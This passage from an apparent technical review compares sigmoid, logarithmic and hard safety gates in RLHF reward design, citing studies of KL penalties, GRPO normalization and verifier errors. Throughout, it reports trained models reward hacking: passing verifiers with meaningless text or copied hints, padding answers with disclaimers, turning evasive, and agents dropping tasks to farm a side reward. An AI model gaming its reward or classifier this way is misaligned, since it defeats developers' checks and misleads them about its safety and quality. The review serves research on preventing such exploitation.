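The study also tested $\sigma(3(x-3))$, where $x$ is the policy's lead over the reference answer. This curve has the form of a sigmoid gate with steepness 3 and threshold 3, and is the closest in the study to a soft threshold gate. Early win rates were low, and reward hacking followed after the curve saturated.

| Lead $x$ | Reward, $\sigma(x)$ | Slope | Reward, $\sigma(3(x-3))$ | Slope |
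|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.998 | 0.007 |

The paper attributes this to the slow start and the abrupt transition, but another of its results suggests that the position of the threshold also mattered. The reward model's preference probability, $\sigma(x)$, tracked the win rate measured by DeepSeek-V3 until the probability reached about 0.8, and above that the relationship weakened. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of 1.39, where the ordinary sigmoid gives 80% of its maximum reward and the shifted one gives less than 1%. Nearly all of the shifted sigmoid's reward is therefore available only in the range where the score is a less reliable measure of quality, compared with 20% of the ordinary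 sigmoid's.

A bounded gate can still draw a policy into the unreliable region if the gate's threshold lies in or beyond that region. The policy's starting point also matters. A chat model whose answers mostly pass the safety threshold is already on the flat part of the gate, whereas a model that starts well below it has to move up the steep part, and how it does so depends on which tricks work on the classifier at those scores.

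### Smaller gains without a critic

A second set of experiments used the helpfulness part of an Anthropic dialogue dataset, four base models and several training algorithms, with GPT-5-nano as the reference judge. Two of the paper's authors also compared 200 pairs of answers by hand. They gave PAR win rates of 70.0 and 71.5 per cent, close to the judge's 68.5 per cent.

PPO training with the raw reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, and PAR prevented the collapse. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. Advantage Actor-Critic, a simpler algorithm with a critic, showed the same contrast on Gemma2-2B, where the final win rate was about 0.40 with the raw reward and 0.74 with PAR.

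PAR helped much less with GRPO, which has no critic. Gemma2-2B was stable with both rewards. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the learned score kept rising. PAR's win rate also fell, but only to about 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against PAR's 0.81.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* interprets this pattern as support for its hypothesis that much of PAR's benefit comes from keeping the critic stable. If so, the large gains with PPO are weak evidence that PAR reduces the incentive to exploit the reward, because a policy can also collapse when large rewards destabilize its critic. The Llama result shows some benefit without a critic, but it covers only one model on one dataset. GRPO may also have weakened the effect of the curve, since group normalization can enlarge the small reward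 differences that saturation leaves.

The paper also concedes that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. PAR mainly helps by keeping performance near its peak for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training before it declines.

### Diminishing returns and a logical AND

The log-sigmoid curve in the comparison came from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They derived it from a definition of what training should achieve, namely a policy that samples answers as the reference policy would if it kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, such a policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

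$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\cdot P(\text{good} \mid y)$$

The best policy under a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$ the two agree if $R = \log P(\text{good} \mid y)$, and other values of $\beta$ only sharpen or soften the preference for good answers. If "good" means better than a reference answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives

$$R = \log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

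The main consequence is diminishing returns. Suppose one answer has a 99 per cent chance of beating the reference and another has a 99.9 per cent chance. With $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A learned model probably cannot distinguish 99 from 99.9 per cent reliably, so most of the tenfold shift would reflect noise.

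The logarithm also gives a meaning to adding rewards. A sum of log-probabilities is the logarithm of a product:

$$\log\sigma(r_1 - r_{1,\text{ref}}) + \log\sigma(r_2 - r_{2,\text{ref}}) = \log\bigl(P(\text{good}_1)\,P(\text{good}_2)\bigr)$$

If the two judgements are independent given the prompt and the answer, the product is the probability that the answer is good in both respects. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being helpful enough and a 90 per cent chance of being harmless enough, while another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither answer, whereas the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

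A product of two probabilities has the same form as the $h \cdot s$ reward in GPT-5's safety training. Taking the logarithm mostly changes the reward for failing answers. Raising the probability of safety from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the logarithmic reward but at most 0.009 to the product. The logarithm therefore gives the policy a much stronger signal for improving these answers, but it has no lower bound.

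Wang and colleagues tested the curve on a small PaLM 2 model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting policy. It also reduced two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score had drifted towards writing lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score kept telling users to see a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The second habit resembles how a policy might exploit a safety classifier.

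When the researchers trained on both scores, adding the raw rewards made hacking worse. The policy optimized for very high harmlessness scores, then exploited the helpfulness model more to make up for the helpfulness score it had lost. The transformed sum reduced this hacking. It also did better when the researchers drew up to 191 answers from the starting model and kept the highest scorer, a procedure that leaves little room for hacking. Part of the improvement therefore came from the logical AND, not from the curve's effect on the incentive to exploit errors.

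The log-sigmoid's weaker performance in the PAR comparison may have to do with the smaller KL penalty used there. Wang and colleagues never set the KL coefficient below about 0.014 for the transformed reward, nearly three times the value in the PAR study. The two studies also used different models and data, so this explanation is uncertain.

### From a quality reward to a safety gate

PAR reshapes the reward for general answer quality, and its experiments include no safety classifier or multiplicative gate. Once PAR's whole reward saturates, the policy has little left to gain, whereas if only the gate saturates, the reward $g(s)\cdot h$ still rises with helpfulness at almost the full rate. A bounded gate might therefore reduce the incentive to exploit the classifier but leave the incentive to exploit the helpfulness scorer, which is usually a learned model too.

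These studies also compare bounded curves with raw or linearly combined rewards, never with a hard gate. They support using a sigmoid gate over a linear safety term, but they don't show whether it is better or worse than a hard gate. Answering that requires experiments that train with graded and yes-or-no safety rewards side by side.

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid did harm unless they subtracted a reference score, because scores learned from comparisons have no fixed zero and can shift from prompt to prompt. A gate avoids this problem if its classifier is trained on safe and unsafe labels. The classifier's raw score then has a meaningful zero because it estimates the log-odds that an answer is acceptable, and their derivation gives $\log\sigma(s)$ without the need to generate a reference answer.

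The closest test of a threshold curve on a separate safety score is by Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of diminishing returns from economics and applied it to a harmlessness reward $r$ before adding the helpfulness reward. With the settings they chose, the transformed harmlessness reward was

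$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(r + 1) & \text{if } r > 0 \\ 2r & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

A small Gemma model trained with this reward won 75 per cent of the decided comparisons on harmlessness, and 52 per cent on helpfulness, against a baseline model trained on the plain sum. The baseline showed recognisable reward hacking. In reply to a remark about food and culture, the baseline praised the remark and then repeated, partly in capitals, that it was no substitute for medical advice, while the model trained with the transformed reward talked about culture.

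The flattening above the threshold accounts for only part of this. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues made the upper part linear again, the win rates against the plain sum were 65 per cent on harmlessness and 60 per cent on helpfulness, so the flattening had raised one rate and lowered the other. When they kept the flattening but removed the steeper penalty below the threshold, the model became evasive and won only 7 per cent of the decided comparisons on helpfulness, so flattening alone did not stop the policy from overdoing harmlessness. The curve is also a limited test of a bounded gate, because a logarithm has no upper bound.

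Some designers go further and withdraw the reward when a score gets too high. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as an exact count of numbers in the answer. Policies had learned to meet the constraints with answers of little substance. To correct this, the paper adds a small fixed bonus for answers that are likely under the reference policy given the request alone. Rewarding likelihood directly had led to repeated phrases, so the bonus applies only within a range set by two reference answers, and above that range the whole reward drops to zero. Across five model configurations trained with GRPO, average answer quality on a ten-point scale rose from 4.51 to 4.59 with this reward, but fell to 2.96 when only the constraints counted. The result reflects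 the combined effect of the bonus and the upper limit. Such a limit would be hard to use in a safety gate, because some of the answers with the highest safety scores really are the safest.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about scores that keep adding reward as they rise, but it settles on a hard rule. The system uses detectors for known exploits, such as garbled text that nobody requested. When a detector fires, the image loses any positive reward it had earned from a model of human preferences. Ban and colleagues give no bonus to images that trigger no detector, so that the detectors would not become new targets. Evading a detector still restores the lost reward, so a policy has a reason to evade it, but it gains nothing by going further once the detector stops firing.

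## The case that the classifier is a target under hard gates too

Under a hard gate, the gating classifier still controls the reward. An unsafe answer that the classifier wrongly passes earns the full $h$, so training makes it more likely, just as it does for good answers. On this view, a policy learns to exploit the classifier's errors whatever the shape of the gate, though the shape affects which errors it exploits.

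Suppose that 40 per cent of a policy's answers to some prompt are safe and pass the classifier, 10 per cent are unsafe and pass, and the other 50 per cent fail. Let every answer have a helpfulness of 1. The policy that maximises the hard gate's reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales. With $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000, so failing answers almost disappear and unsafe passing answers grow from 10 to 20 per cent of the output. The total share of unsafe answers may still fall if most of the failing ones were unsafe, but nearly all the unsafe answers that remain are ones the classifier misses.

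Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed a policy exploiting a pass/fail reward that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems. A set of rules compared each answer with the known solution, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. Fine-tuning this model had improved both its precision and its recall on test data. After about 450 training iterations, the training reward rose sharply, while the reward based on reference judgments from GPT-4o ended in a steep decline. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text.

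The same verifier without the fine-tuning was not exploited in training, although it too accepted many such answers when Huang and colleagues tested it directly. A different kind of verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of the reference judge throughout its run. So a pass/fail reward does not always lead to exploitation, and much depends on the classifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this. In its experiments, language models judged answers to medical and science questions yes or no on each of several criteria. The policy trained with a grader that agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 per cent of judgements peaked at step 200, while the policy trained with a grader that agreed on 92 per cent was still improving at the end.

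### How noise turns a hard gate into a soft one

A hard gate pays a passing answer nothing for a higher score, but training does not work on one answer at a time. It shifts the probabilities of many similar answers, whose scores vary with their wording, and the classifier's own noise adds to the variation. Suppose that a policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, here called the spread. Each score is then $m + \sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and the pass rate is

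$$P(s \ge \tau) = P\left(Z \ge \frac{\tau - m}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{m-\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. If all the answers are equally helpful, the expected reward is $h$ times this pass rate. The gate is a switch for each answer, yet the expected reward is a smooth S-shaped curve in the policy's mean score.

| Mean score | Pass rate (%) | Gain from one more spread (percentage points) |
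|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50.0 | 34.1 |
| One spread above | 84.1 | 13.6 |
| Two spreads above | 97.7 | 2.1 |
| Three spreads above | 99.9 | 0.1 |

A policy whose typical answer already passes still gains from raising its mean score, because fewer answers then fall below the threshold. The curve of pass probability against mean score stays within 0.01 of a sigmoid with steepness $k = 1.7/\sigma$. If scores run from 0 to 1 with a spread of $\sigma = 0.085$, a hard gate rewards a higher mean about as much as a sigmoid gate with $k = 20$ rewards a higher score on a single answer.

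This changes the earlier example about cleaning chemicals, in which the original answer earned the most reward under the hard gate and the version padded with warnings earned the most under the soft gate. Suppose each version is instead a way of answering, with scores that have a spread of 1 around the earlier values. The original has a mean of 1 and a pass rate of 84.1 per cent, so its expected reward under the hard gate is $0.80 \times 0.841 = 0.67$. Removing the risky detail raises the mean to 2 and gives $0.70 \times 0.977 = 0.68$. Adding warnings gives $0.79 \times 0.977 = 0.77$, so the version with warnings now earns the most under the hard gate too.

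A policy can get the same gain by making its scores more consistent. If the mean is one spread above the threshold, halving the spread raises the pass rate to 97.7 per cent, as would doubling the excess score. For small changes, reducing $\sigma$ raises the pass rate $(m-\tau)/\sigma$ times as much as raising $m$ by the same amount, so it is twice as effective when the mean is two spreads above the threshold. A chat model might make its scores more consistent by settling on one form of answer that reliably passes. If the mean is below the threshold, a policy gains by making its scores more varied instead.

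The smoothing is standard mathematics. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses the fact that averaging a function over Gaussian noise in its input makes it differentiable everywhere, even if the original is not. *Leveraging Randomized Smoothing for Optimal Control of Nonsmooth Dynamical Systems* (2022) attributes part of reinforcement learning's success on problems with abrupt changes to the same effect, since a policy that samples its actions also adds noise.

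The derivation assumes that scores are normally distributed, which may not hold for chat models. Scores could fall into two clusters, with refusals far above the threshold and full answers far below it. Hardly any answers would then lie near the threshold, and a model would raise its pass rate by refusing more often rather than by pushing the scores of passing answers higher. The derivation also gives a curve that flattens, so a hard gate resembles a saturating sigmoid. It does not show that a hard gate is as open to score-chasing as a linear term or a logarithmic barrier.

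### Which errors a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict which of a classifier's weaknesses a policy will exploit first. They define the exposure of a pattern as the number of rewarded examples of it to expect in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step, and $\hat{p}$ is the rate at which the starting policy produces the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that makes up 2.13 per cent of answers and passes 61 per cent of the time has an exposure of 3.3. One that makes up 0.59 per cent and passes 90 per cent of the time has an exposure of 1.35, so the policy should exploit it later even though it passes more often.

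The experiments used 14 patterns of worthless answers to mathematics problems, such as empty or meaningless text and bare claims to be correct. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO for 300 steps with no KL penalty. Its only reward was the verdict of a language-model judge, and the researchers used seven judges. On its own, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. They replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the training examples with each pattern, varying the percentages so that the patterns the judge accepted most were not always the most common.

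Exploitation began in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only 6 of them, and the pattern the policy produced most often in only 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became established. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure ranked lower on one of exposure's two factors. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six.

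All of this happened under pass/fail rewards, which supports the claim that a policy can exploit a classifier without any reward for excess score. These results do not show how often exploitation arises naturally. The three unseeded control runs showed no exploitation, and in most of the main runs planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues propose measuring exposure before training to find the loophole a policy is likely to exploit first.

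Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, which the base policy solved in one or two of eight attempts. Group normalization explains at least part of this. In a group of eight answers of which a share $q$ pass, a passing answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers on hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted nearly two thirds, which gives an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. A worthless answer that passes therefore gets the largest advantage when few other answers pass. For a safety gate, the equivalent of a hard problem would be a prompt on which the policy rarely produces an acceptable answer.

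### Rising acceptance and falling correctness

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the clearest example of a pass/fail reward going wrong. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward. Training raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent.

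In a small, purpose-built setup, a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters had to replace six digits according to given rules and write out the resulting twelve digits. The check covered only the last two. Every prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest contained an error, so copying the hint passed the check without solving the task. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and failing answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty. Each run used only 320 sampled answers. The reported shares are means over five runs, tested on 32 prompts with four answers each. All five runs moved in the same direction.

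The reward did not favour copying, because a copied hint and a correct solution both earned 1. At the start, correct solutions made up 44 per cent of accepted answers. If training had made all accepted answers more likely by the same factor, correctness should have risen to near 44 per cent. It fell to 2.2 per cent instead, and the fall must come from how the updates change the model.

Moya and colleagues separate two causes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the check accepts, $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and $z$ the log-odds of a wrong accepted answer against a correct one. For the groups of correct ($G$), wrongly accepted ($H$) and rejected ($N$) answers, let $v_G$, $v_H$ and $v_N$ be the directions in which the model's parameters must move to raise each group's log-probability fastest. In the limit of very small, exact training steps,

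$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\Bigl[(v_H - v_G)\cdot(v_G - v_N) + q\,\lVert v_H - v_G\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The second term in the brackets is never negative, and it grows with $q$. Wrong accepted answers contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so a large share tends to grow. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also favour wrong accepted answers over correct ones, as might happen if both depend on the same formatting. If it is negative and large enough, the share of wrong accepted answers shrinks instead.

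In the paper's simpler simulations, the initial share of errors among accepted answers determined the outcome. At 10 per cent, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. The language model started with errors in 56 per cent of its accepted answers, a far higher share than most developers would expect from a safety classifier on ordinary outputs. The result therefore shows that a hard reward can produce severe reward hacking, but provides little evidence about how likely that is with a good classifier.

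Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor reading only the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients can tell whether every accepted answer is correct or some are errors, because the complete record looks the same in both cases. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, but graded scores would have the same problem, since the classifier computes them without access to the truth. Outside information helps. Correctness reached 95.2 per cent when the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and steered the updates away from the errors they found.

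### What pass/fail verdicts hide

A developer who sees only verdicts also can't see how the underlying scores are changing. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats each pass/fail verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a single cutoff. Multiplying every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive factor changes the scores but leaves each on the same side, so no verdict changes. The pass-rate formula gives the same result, because $(m-\tau)/\sigma$ stays fixed when $m-\tau$ and $\sigma$ are multiplied by the same factor.

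A third grade adds a second cutoff, which makes the stretch visible. In an example with cutoffs at 0 and −1, the scores have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. Stretching them around 0 by a factor of 1.5 leaves 84.1 per cent above the upper cutoff but raises the share below the lower cutoff from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent. Cole proves that if the scores follow a joint normal distribution before and after the change, two fixed cutoffs rule out every stretch of this kind.

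To test the idea, Cole fitted a statistical model to one language-model judge's scores on seven criteria, for mathematics problems and for science problems, and stretched one criterion at a time. None of the 14 stretches changed the distribution of pass/fail verdicts. With three grades instead of two, a test using 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5 per cent of the time, but only if it was given both distributions in advance. Cole constructed these changes, and searches through the outputs of real training runs found no exact, naturally occurring case.

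The finding matters more for monitoring than for incentives. A change in the policy that leaves every verdict the same has no effect on the reward, so a hard gate creates no incentive for it. But policies can also change in ways the reward doesn't reinforce, so a stable pass rate is weak evidence that the scores are stable. Most gating classifiers compute a score anyway, so a developer can base the reward on the verdict and still record the score.

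Cole goes further and recommends rewarding three grades as 0, 0.5 and 1. That would soften the reward and leave the most troublesome case unsolved. If a policy adopts a style that raises the score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion reflects overall quality, even continuous scores cannot distinguish the style from real improvement. In one constructed example, two policies received identical grades although their implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points.

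### A hard gate pays every passing answer alike

The main reply to this position is that a hard gate does reward errors, but the classifier's score does not make one passing error worth more than another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state formally in *Wrong the Same Way* that, at the optimum under a KL penalty, a pass/fail reward shifts probability from rejected answers to accepted ones and keeps the odds among the accepted ones the same as in the reference policy.

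Take two unsafe answers that are equally likely at the start, both with a helpfulness of 1, one scoring 1 and the other 3. Under a hard gate with its threshold at 0 they stay equally likely. The sigmoid gate with $k = 2$ pays them 0.881 and 0.998. At the optimum this makes the higher-scoring answer 3.2 times as likely as the other if $\beta$ is 0.1, and more than 100,000 times as likely if $\beta$ is 0.01. A small difference in pay can thus decide which errors survive when the KL penalty is weak, provided that training runs long enough to approach the optimum. (Both gates still rank passing answers by helpfulness, so a dangerous answer that slips through can beat a cautious one on that ground.)

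Some evidence fits the view that a hard gate acts as a filter rather than a target. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on short programming tasks. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and another used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Programs often passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and close to half of those programs were verifiably wrong. However, the share of such programs did not grow over 400 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty. On held-out tasks, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points below the one trained on the larger set. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the model to seek new ones. Results were broadly the same for two other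 models of similar size, although Zhang claims nothing about larger models or longer runs.

The filter describes an optimum, but practical training approaches it in small steps on parameters that all prompts share. Li and colleagues studied this difference by training a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one specified wrong answer to each. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, wrong answers fell from about 13 to 2.5 per cent of accepted answers. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64, they ended at an average of 16 per cent, with individual runs between 2 and 56 per cent. At three times the learning rate, the shared wrong answer came to dominate.

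This happens because when the verifier accepts an answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on other problems, and a rejection makes it less likely. Giving each problem its own parameters removed the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier studies disagree about whether training amplifies a verifier's errors. Zhang's largest group of wrongly accepted programs contained 55 programs, all different, which leaves little for shared parameters to reinforce. A safety classifier that gives credit for warnings on every kind of prompt would be closer to the case where the same wrong answer is accepted on many problems.

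A hard gate can also favour one type of error over another when the judge passes one more often than the other. In three of Lyu and colleagues' two-pattern runs, the first pattern to take over later gave way to the second, which the judge accepted more often. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, the group's average reward approached that pattern's pass rate, so only a pattern that passed more often could still gain.

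The reply is also weaker if the classifier's verdict on the same text varies. Two of Lyu and colleagues' judges sampled their verdicts at random, as language-model judges often do. An answer well above the threshold then passes more reliably than one just above it, so under a hard gate, even a single fixed answer gets a higher reward on average if its underlying score is higher.

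## How much incentive remains once an output has passed

A sigmoid never becomes completely flat, so a higher classifier score always earns slightly more reward, even among outputs that have passed. The case for bounded gates relies on saturation to end this incentive, but saturation only reduces it. How much the remaining difference in reward matters depends on its size relative to the coefficient $\beta$ under a KL penalty, or to the spread of rewards in the group under group normalization. That spread can be as small as the difference itself. The examples below are calculations with invented scores, not measurements from training runs.

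### Small differences under a KL penalty

The optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each output's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this by setting the derivative of the objective to zero for each output, with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

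The constant of proportionality is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(R(a)-R(b))/\beta}$$

Under a hard gate, the exponent is zero for two equally helpful outputs that both pass, so their relative odds are the same as in the reference policy, however small $\beta$ is.

If the reward is the sigmoid $\sigma(2s)$ alone, an output with a score of 2 receives 0.9820 and one with a score of 3 receives 0.9975, a difference of 0.0155. The table shows how much the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the lower-scoring one. The barrier is $0.1\log s$ and the linear term is $0.1s$, as in the earlier comparison of slopes.

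| Curve | Extra reward, $s=2$ to $s=3$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate, or hinge above its margin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0155 | 1.17 | 4.7 | 5.5 million |
| Log barrier | 0.0405 | 1.5 | 58 | $4\times10^{17}$ |
| Linear term | 0.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | $3\times10^{43}$ |

How far a bounded reward can shift the odds therefore depends on $\beta$. An output with a score of 2 is at most 0.018 below the sigmoid's ceiling, so at $\beta = 0.1$ no higher score can multiply the odds by more than 1.2. At $\beta = 0.001$ the limit is 65 million, which is too high to matter in practice. The experiments with Preference as Reward used a reward between 0 and 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.005, at which raising the score from 2 to 3 multiplies the odds by 22. If 1 per cent of the passing outputs scored 3 at the start and the rest scored 2, those scoring 3 would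 make up about 18 per cent at the optimum.

The sigmoid's advantage over the other two rising curves grows with the score. Raising the score from 3 to 4 at $\beta = 0.01$ multiplies the odds by 1.24 under the sigmoid, by 18 under the barrier and still by 22,000 under the linear term.

A hard gate can still reduce variety among passing outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum for a pass/fail reward approaches the reference policy restricted to passing outputs. With no penalty, any distribution over passing outputs is equally good, including one that always gives the same answer. A real model may also be unable to represent the restricted reference policy exactly, and a small $\beta$ can then favour a much narrower policy. In Dymetman's example, three of the five possible outputs pass. One policy keeps roughly the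 reference proportions but fails 7 per cent of the time, while another fails 2 per cent of the time and puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. With these numbers, the narrow policy achieves a better objective value once $\beta$ drops below about 0.064. However, if each output's verdict is fixed, the reward does not steer the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores.

### Short runs stop before the optimum

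These factors describe where training would end, and most runs stop much earlier. An idealised update shows the effect of stopping. Suppose that each step multiplies every output's probability by $e^{\eta R}$, with a small step size $\eta$, and then rescales. After $T$ steps without a KL penalty, the policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta T R(y)}$$

which is the optimum for $\beta = 1/(\eta T)$. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as a KL penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$, a run of 300 steps, the length Lyu and colleagues used, corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.033 and multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output by only 1.6. Reaching the factor of 5.5 million would take 10,000 steps.

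Real updates change parameters that all outputs share, so this exact correspondence does not hold. The calculation still supports the defenders of saturation when the policy learns from the raw reward, because a difference of 0.0155 then has little effect in a few hundred steps. But many systems do not train on the raw reward.

### How group normalization undoes saturation

Suppose that all eight outputs in a GRPO group pass with a helpfulness of 1, four with a gate value of 0.982 and four with 0.998. The mean is 0.990, so each reward is about 0.008 from it, and the sample standard deviation is about 0.0083. The advantages are

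$$\hat{A} = \pm\frac{0.00776}{0.00829} \approx \pm 0.94$$

Under a hard gate, a group with four failures and four passes gets the same advantages. Its rewards are 0 and 1, so each is 0.5 from the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.535 also gives 0.94. When all eight outputs pass the hard gate, every advantage is zero.

Normalization removes the sizes of the rewards and keeps only their relative positions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scale factor shared by all the outputs in a group cancels from the advantage. Giving the safety score a smaller weight therefore changes nothing when it is the only part of the reward that varies. Moving further along the sigmoid also changes little. Four outputs with a score of 5 and four with a score of 6 also get advantages of ±0.94, even though their rewards differ by only 0.00004.

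Normalization also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss, so the division enlarges the reward differences but not the penalty. In the example, the division turns a reward difference of 0.0155 into an advantage difference of 1.87, about 120 times as large. As long as groups stay evenly split, a $\beta$ of 0.1 restrains the policy about as much as 0.0008 would without the division. If developers instead subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing, the division enlarges both.

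Groups in which every output gets the same verdict are common. *PAPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a right-or-wrong reward and found that the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent as the model improved. That share includes groups in which every answer failed. In groups where every answer passed, a soft gate could produce nonzero advantages again, based only on differences in the classifier's score.

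Researchers often treat groups in which every answer passes as wasted data, because they give no training signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) studies a way to use these groups by adding artificial samples with zero reward, without ranking the passing answers. If a group of eight passing answers gains one such sample, all eight get an advantage of 0.33, whatever their scores.

### Evidence that tiny rewards can take over

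*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest experimental evidence that normalization can give a small reward term this much influence. Wang trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a set of simulated, text-based household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. The agents also predicted what they would observe next, and each step added $\lambda$ times the change in prediction accuracy to the reward. These additions could total at most $\lambda$ per episode, and $\lambda$ was 0.1 in the standard setup.

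The success reward is a hundred times as large, but it does not vary in a group where every attempt fails. If the prediction term provides most of the remaining variation, the advantage is

$$\frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

where $s_i$ is the total change in accuracy on attempt $i$, $\bar{s}$ its group mean and $\sigma_s$ its standard deviation. The coefficient $\lambda$ has gone. In every run that kept both this reward and the ordinary division, the agents became nearly perfect at prediction and stopped completing tasks. Values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 for $\lambda$ all led to success rates of 0 or 1 per cent. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the prediction reward.

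*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposed that rewards should be bounded, but Wang concludes that a bound on the total reward does not bound its influence after normalization. The parallel with a safety gate is imperfect, because Wang's groups consisted of failures and the small term measured the agent's own predictability. The software also normalized up to 200 individual steps together, which allowed advantages of 7 to 9, whereas no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.5. Variation alone was not enough to cause collapse, since the policy also needed a way to exploit the signal. Still, the experiment changed one factor at a time, so it isolates the division in normalization as a cause.

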